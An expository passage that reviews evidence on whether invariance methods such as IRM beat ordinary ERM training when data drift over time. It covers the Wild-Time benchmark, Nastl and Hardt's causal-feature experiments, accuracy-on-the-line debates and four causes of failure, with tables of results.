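On seed 1 alone, the method reduces ERM's error by 20%, but over five seeds the reduction is 11%. This is still about 3.5 standard errors, so the method does beat plain ERM on these data. However, normalising ERM's inputs achieves most of the same reduction, and the method's remaining lead of 0.01 is only one standard error. Shuffling the environment labels does not change the mean error, so there is no sign that the inferred environments help.

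With 20 seeds the standard error would fall to about 0.005, and a lead of 0.01 would be easier to tell from noise. But more seeds can't make up for having only four cut-off dates. A lead of 0.01 on average could come from a lead of 0.07 at one date and a deficit of 0.01 at each of the other three. The analyst would then need to find out what changed after that date and whether it is likely to happen again.

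## What comparisons on real data have found

Most of the gains described so far come from papers that introduced the winning method. Researchers who compare methods without proposing their own usually report less favourable results. On real data, they have seldom found an invariance method that consistently beats ERM, though the reasons differ between datasets.

### Six tasks split by date

*Wild-Time* (Yao et al., 2022) remains useful because all its test data are later than its training data. It compares 13 methods on six tasks: predicting American high-school students' gender from yearbook portraits, classifying land use in satellite images, predicting hospital readmission, predicting death in hospital, tagging news headlines, and assigning preprints to a subject from their titles. Two of the methods, Group DRO and LISA, share authors with the benchmark, but a third, IRM, does not.

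The table gives accuracy in percent, except for hospital deaths, where it gives the AUC. The first column covers held-out cases from the training period. IRM used time windows, either overlapping or separate, as its environments.

| Task | ERM, training period | ERM, later | IRM, later, overlapping windows | IRM, later, separate windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 97.99 | 79.50 | 80.46 | 77.21 |
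| Satellite images | 58.07 | 54.07 | 45.00 | 49.67 |
| Readmission | 73.00 | 61.33 | 56.53 | 54.31 |
| Hospital deaths | 90.89 | 72.89 | 76.16 | 73.08 |
| News headlines | 79.40 | 70.42 | 70.21 | 69.58 |
| Preprints | 53.78 | 45.94 | 35.75 | 38.85 |

ERM lost accuracy on every task. The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 20%, but the average from these figures is 11.5 points, or 14.6% of the accuracy in the training period. Even that is probably more than a typical user would see, because Yao and colleagues tried several cut-off dates for each dataset and kept the one with the largest drop. They also left out a rainfall dataset on which the passage of time made little difference. The benchmark therefore tests how methods cope with drift but can't show how common drift is.

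With overlapping windows, IRM did better than ERM on two of the six tasks, hospital deaths and portraits. Both leads are weak evidence, because each figure is an average over three random seeds and results varied widely between seeds. On hospital deaths, the standard deviation between seeds was 9.0 points for ERM and 6.3 for IRM, so IRM's lead of 3.3 points is about half its standard error. The lead on portraits is about a quarter of its standard error. IRM trailed ERM by about 13 standard errors on both satellite images and preprints. The results are similar when each model is scored on its worst later period instead of the average, with IRM again ahead on portraits and hospital deaths, level on news and behind on the rest.

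Invariance looks most promising for predicting hospital deaths. All five of the methods that Yao and colleagues class as invariant learning beat ERM on this task, by 0.8 to 5.1 points. But they were all compared with the same three ERM runs, so one unlucky run could account for all five leads. When Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a third of the training data, all five beat ERM again, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. This is mild evidence of a real gain, but confirming it would take many more seeds.

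### Where IRM lost its accuracy

The runs on a third of the data also include scores for the training period, which help to explain the two large losses.

| Task | ERM, training period | IRM, training period | ERM, later | IRM, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 51.74 | 45.19 | 50.63 | 44.11 |
| Preprints | 53.55 | 46.20 | 46.07 | 35.85 |
| Hospital deaths | 89.53 | 88.24 | 71.06 | 73.13 |

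On satellite images, IRM was 6.5 points behind ERM in both the training period and the later period, so drift did not cause the gap. On preprints, about seven points of IRM's ten-point deficit were already present in the training period. Only the results on hospital deaths show the pattern that an invariance method is meant to produce, with slightly lower accuracy than ERM in the training period and higher accuracy later.

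The invariance penalty may not have caused these deficits. In the full satellite experiment, eight of the 12 alternatives to ERM scored between 43.9 and 45.0. These include IRM and group DRO, but also fine-tuning and two self-supervised methods, which first learn from images without labels. Methods this different are unlikely to have all failed for a reason specific to invariance, and some shared difference from ERM in the training procedure seems more likely. Yao and colleagues also used a penalty weight of 1 for IRM on all six tasks. That is small by the standards of other studies, and a small weight should leave the model close to ERM. The results are good evidence that IRM as implemented there is a poor choice for these tasks, but weaker evidence against the principle of invariance.

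The choice of windows also affected IRM's accuracy. Separate windows raised it by 4.7 points on satellite images and 3.1 on preprints, and lowered it on the other four tasks. Yao and colleagues also ran IRM without their adaptation to time. They conclude that the adaptation helps, but IRM had a higher average without it on four of the six tasks. The unadapted version scored 71.7% on news headlines, ahead of ERM, but fell behind on portraits. The tasks on which IRM comes out ahead therefore depend on how the analyst defines the environments, as one would expect if most of the small differences are noise.

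Some of the other methods did better than ERM on particular tasks, but none did so consistently. On preprints, continual-learning methods scored about 50%, compared with 45.9% for ERM. They used no labels from the test years, but they trained on the years in order, so the latest years had the most influence. The best of them also beat ERM by 5 points on readmission, but on satellite images they were 10 points behind.

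### Hospital records over time

Hospital records are a useful test of whether methods can find stable relations, because treatments, patients and record-keeping all change over time. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022, *Scientific Reports*) compared methods on intensive-care records divided by year. Neither invariance training nor adaptation to unlabelled later records made the models more robust than ERM.

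The hospital records may be part of the difficulty. To protect privacy, the MIMIC-IV database, which Yao and colleagues used for both hospital tasks, gives the year of admission only as a three-year range. Their training data cover 2008 to 2013, so there are only two periods to compare, however the analyst arranges the windows.

A different approach, which has worked on hospital data, is to group different measurements of the same bodily quantity into clinical concepts defined by experts. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a study in which Nestor and colleagues trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Models trained on raw records lost much of their accuracy when the hospital changed its clinical information system in 2008, while models that used the clinical concepts remained surprisingly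 accurate.

Nastl and Hardt suggest that this could count as support for causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relations. A simpler possible explanation is that the new system changed how staff recorded measurements such as blood pressure, without changing blood pressure itself or its relation to survival. Grouping the old and new codes would then make the inputs consistent, without anyone needing to know whether blood pressure affects survival. In either case, the stability came from people who knew what the measurements meant. A method using a training penalty would have had to learn the same grouping from the data, and the records from before 2008 contained no sign that the codes were about to change.

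### Causal features against all features

The experiments by Nastl and Hardt themselves test the conjecture behind the whole approach, that a model built on the causes of the target should transfer better. They used 16 classification tasks on tables of data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each, the model trains on some groups (the "domains") and the test uses another. For each task, they sorted the features using published research and, for some medical tasks, the advice of a practitioner:

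- A feature is *causal* if it almost certainly influences the target and the reverse is hard to argue.
- It is *arguably causal* if it meets that standard, if influence may run in both directions, or if an influence is plausible but uncertain.
- It is *anti-causal* if the target almost certainly influences it and the reverse is hard to argue.

In the diabetes task, for example, education and former smoking are causal, obesity is arguably causal, and high blood pressure is anti-causal. The table gives the number of features of each kind for five of the tasks.

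| Task | Domains | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | US regions | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | US regions | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Type of insurance | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Solving a problem in an online course | Schools | 15 | 13 | 9 |

They then trained up to 23 kinds of model on each set of features, with 50 settings for each, and chose among the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new one, up to the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features also did better than those with only the strictly causal ones in all 16 tasks.

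Using causal features also didn't generally reduce the loss of accuracy in the new domain. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the model with all features had a clearly smaller drop. The model with causal features had the smaller drop only when predicting deaths in hospital, where it had learned to predict the more common outcome for nearly everyone. Making the same prediction for everyone can keep the drop small, so a small drop alone isn't a reason to prefer a model.

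Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had any. This is surprising, because in two of those tasks the anti-causal features did extremely badly in the new domain when used alone. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them, IRM, REx and three similar invariance methods never improved on ordinary models trained on the hand-picked, arguably causal features. Poor tuning is a less likely explanation here, because Nastl and Hardt tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 100,000. Invariant causal prediction returned at least one cause in only one of six tasks, so its tendency to return an empty set also appears on real data.

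### How far these results reach

Nastl and Hardt acknowledge, among other objections to their own study, that they may have misclassified some features. For instance, they list marital status as a cause of diabetes because research has linked stress in marriage to the disease, but not everyone would accept that. To see how much such mistakes could matter, they removed the causal features one at a time and added other features one at a time to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. Almost none did clearly better than the full set in the new domain, regardless of how their features were classified.

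The results from random subsets are reassuring but not conclusive. With 25 features there are more than 33 million possible subsets, and with thousands of features, a sample of 500 covers almost none of them. Each subset also got less tuning than the models in the main comparison (four kinds of model with ten settings each), so the test could have missed a small advantage.

The one exception was the online course, where the subsets that did better all lacked the same feature, the skill that a problem tests, such as rounding. Yet this is one of the clearest causes in the study, since some skills are harder than others. Perhaps the effect of the skill depends on what a school has taught, which would make it a real cause with an unstable effect. Nastl and Hardt leave the question open, but they give a similar example from education research, where smaller classes improved results in Tennessee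 but much less in California.

Another objection is that the differences between US regions may be too mild for causal features to do better. In theory, causal features give the best worst-case accuracy when the other variables can change by any amount, and Nastl and Hardt found in simulations that the change has to be strong before causal features have an advantage. They offer a similar explanation for their results. If the domains differ only by covariate shift, the best prediction for a given input is the same in every domain, and a flexible model with enough data and all the features will come close to it.

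The evidence is also limited for forecasting because the domains in the seven tasks described in detail are places, schools or groups of people, not periods. Such data have no counterpart to a new kind of flu virus or a new information system. Some tasks also leave little room for any method to stand out. In the diabetes task, the best model's accuracy in the new domain is only about one percentage point higher than that of a constant prediction.

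*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that Nastl and Hardt never checked whether each causal feature had a stable relation to the target. It finds concept shift for several features they call causal, and stable relations for some they don't. On this view, their study shows that these data violate the assumptions behind causal prediction, not that causal prediction fails when those assumptions hold.

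The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory, only the idea that its assumptions are realistic. Both accounts imply that a model needs features with a stable relation to the target, and in these tables a feature's causal status was a poor guide to whether its relation was stable. The query "symptoms of flu" remained useful even though it was an effect of illness, and the tested skill did not transfer despite being a cause.

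### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful correlations

A more general defence of invariance is that popular benchmarks don't test it. If a model relies on a spurious feature whose correlation with the label later reverses, the feature should raise its accuracy in training conditions and lower it in the new ones. The models with the highest accuracy in training conditions should then often be among the worst in new conditions. But on most benchmarks, models that do better in training conditions also do better in new ones, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*.

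Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern is a fault of the datasets. They derive conditions under which a change in the distribution would expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they checked still had the pattern, so ERM's good results on them don't show how it would do if a harmful correlation reversed. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to make better tests.

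A dangerous correlation can pass an ordinary test, as in an older medical example that Nastl and Hardt also discuss. Researchers built a model to find pneumonia patients at low risk of death, who could safely be treated at home. In the hospital records, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A model that treats asthma as a sign of low risk would stay accurate on later patients as long as hospitals kept this policy. If doctors used the model to send asthma patients home, the correlation would reverse. Splitting the old records by time could not have revealed this, because the policy never changed in them.

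The complaint about benchmarks has some independent support. Dong and colleagues report that the NICO++ team, which built a collection of 200,000 images, measured covariate shift and concept shift in earlier datasets and found that these covered only a narrow range. But a benchmark chosen because ERM fails on it will make alternatives to ERM look good. It can show whether a method works when a harmful correlation reverses, but not how often that happens in practice, which an analyst also needs to know when deciding whether to give up useful features.

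### What an average can hide

Harmful correlations may be more common than overall scores suggest. Suppose that model A is 80% accurate in training conditions and model B 90%, partly because B uses a spurious feature. The later test set has 700 cases in which the feature works as before and 300 in which it is reversed:

| | Feature works as before (700) | Feature reversed (300) | All later cases |
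|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Model B | 90% | 45% | 76.5% |

Model B is better overall, so the two models lie "on the line", but B is much worse on almost a third of the cases.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that searches a test set for subsets on which models that do better in training conditions do worse. In widely used benchmarks, the method found such subsets, sometimes containing more than half of the test cases. Since it searches for subsets with this property, one would expect it to find a few by chance. It matters more that the cases in a subset have something recognisable in common, because an analyst can then ask whether such cases will become more frequent.

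On the satellite images in WILDS, the benchmark from which Yao and colleagues took theirs, models did much worse on some regions of the world, above all Africa, but only on images from later years. Testing on new images from the training years would not have revealed the problem, nor would averaging over all regions in the later years. Invariance methods that had succeeded on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST also did not beat ERM on the ten real-world datasets in WILDS.

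The clearest sign of harm in data over time comes from the large tabular datasets of Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko. As the training set grew, their neural networks sometimes improved on the training period but got worse on later data, as would be expected if they were learning patterns that didn't last. These were real forecasting tasks with natural drift, so accuracy on the line, where models that do better on the training distribution also do better on shifted data, isn't universal. However, the study didn't test any invariance methods, and validating on a later period did much of what an invariance penalty is meant to do.

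Removing a harmful correlation can bring only a small gain. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that invariance methods do best when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, as colour does in Colored MNIST, and have more trouble when it is complex and changes subtly, as in DomainBed. In the paper's own version of Colored MNIST, IRM was 72% accurate and ERM 69% with 500 training images. With 2,000 images, the gap narrowed to one point, with IRM at 91% and ERM at 90%, while a model given only grey images reached 93%. Colour did far less damage in this version than in the original, where ERM was 17% accurate.

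### Larger networks and pretrained models

Evidence from data collected over time supports only a modest version of the idea that models trained on very large and varied data might need no special method because that data already covers many conditions.

In *Wild-Time*, ERM's accuracy on later satellite images rose from 48.0% with a small network to 54.1% with the best one, a gain larger than the 4-point loss over time. On preprints, replacing a compact pretrained language model with the larger BERT raised ERM's accuracy from 45.9% to 47.5%. Training the compact model on the years in order raised accuracy by almost three times as much. These networks are small by present standards, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

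More recently, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko tested foundation models for tabular data. Newer models, such as TabPFN v3.5 and Kumo, made better use of additional data than TabPFN v3 and TabICL v2 did, even when the test data were later than the training data. For some models and tasks, such as those using market data or flight delays, performance still stopped improving or got worse as the amount of data grew. Pretraining seems to be improving these models' predictions, but drift can still affect them.

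Salaudeen makes a similar point in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, objecting to the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. A large dataset helps if it includes conditions in which the spurious relation fails. If every hospital in the data sends asthma patients to intensive care, more records from those hospitals will only make the model more confident in the spurious relation.

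### Four ways to fail

It is hard to tell from an overall score why a method failed, so Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues propose splitting the error into components (*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, 2022). The comparisons above suggest four main causes of failure, which produce different patterns in the results.

| Cause | What to expect in the results | Possible example |
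|---|---|---|
| No harmful spurious feature | Models that are better in training conditions are also better later | Most popular benchmarks |
| Weak environments | The invariant model behaves much like ERM, and small differences depend on how the periods are drawn | Hospital tasks with two time blocks |
| Concept shift | Giving more weight to recent data helps | Preprints |
| Lost predictive information | The invariant model is already worse in training conditions | Strictly causal features |

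A model can lose accuracy over time without having learned a harmful spurious feature. On news headlines, all 11 methods that Yao and colleagues tried scored between 69.4% and 71.2% on later data, well below the 79.4% that ERM reached in the training period. Later headlines contain names and events that no model saw in training. If that is the main difficulty, removing features can't help, because the models lack knowledge of those names and events.

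IRM may have failed to help because its environments were weak, meaning that a harmful feature looked stable in all of them. Yao and colleagues used only three windows for satellite images and for news. According to the theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues, three environments can rule out at most two unstable features in a linear model, and overlapping windows may rule out fewer. However, weak environments don't explain why IRM lost 10 points on preprints, because they give the penalty little to act on, so the model should end up close to ERM.

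**Concept shift.** Yao and colleagues found that the mix of labels changed over time in all six tasks. They didn't separate concept shift from covariate shift, but a change in the label mix can by itself change the relation between inputs and target. For example, a preprint title might be equally typical of computer security and machine learning. If the two fields publish equally many papers, the paper has a 50% chance of belonging to machine learning. If machine learning grows to publish three times as many papers as security, the chance rises to 75%, even though authors in each field choose their titles as before. Recent years are a better guide to the new mix than old ones, which is consistent with the success of the methods that trained on the years in order. Invariance can't help with the effect of a changing label mix unless the method also adjusts for the new mix.

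Restricting a model to causal or stable features can discard predictive information. Five features out of 7,491 are unlikely to predict deaths in hospital well, however stable they are. In 7 of the 16 tasks that Nastl and Hardt studied, the models with causal features did little more than predict the more common label. This loss is easiest to see when the models are compared in training conditions. A model that is far behind there needs a large change in the distribution before its stability gives it an advantage. Poor training can also lower a model's scores in this comparison, as may have happened with IRM on satellite images, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two causes.

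Several causes can operate at once. On preprints, the relation between titles and subjects was probably changing, the time windows were probably poor environments, and IRM was behind ERM from the start. The readmission result is harder to explain. When Yao and colleagues added the later years to the training data, ERM's accuracy on those years rose on every other task, but on readmission it fell from 61.3% to 57.2%. The drop is especially surprising because the added data appear to include many of the test cases. Later readmissions may be harder to predict from the recorded diagnoses and treatments, or the runs may have been too noisy to tell.
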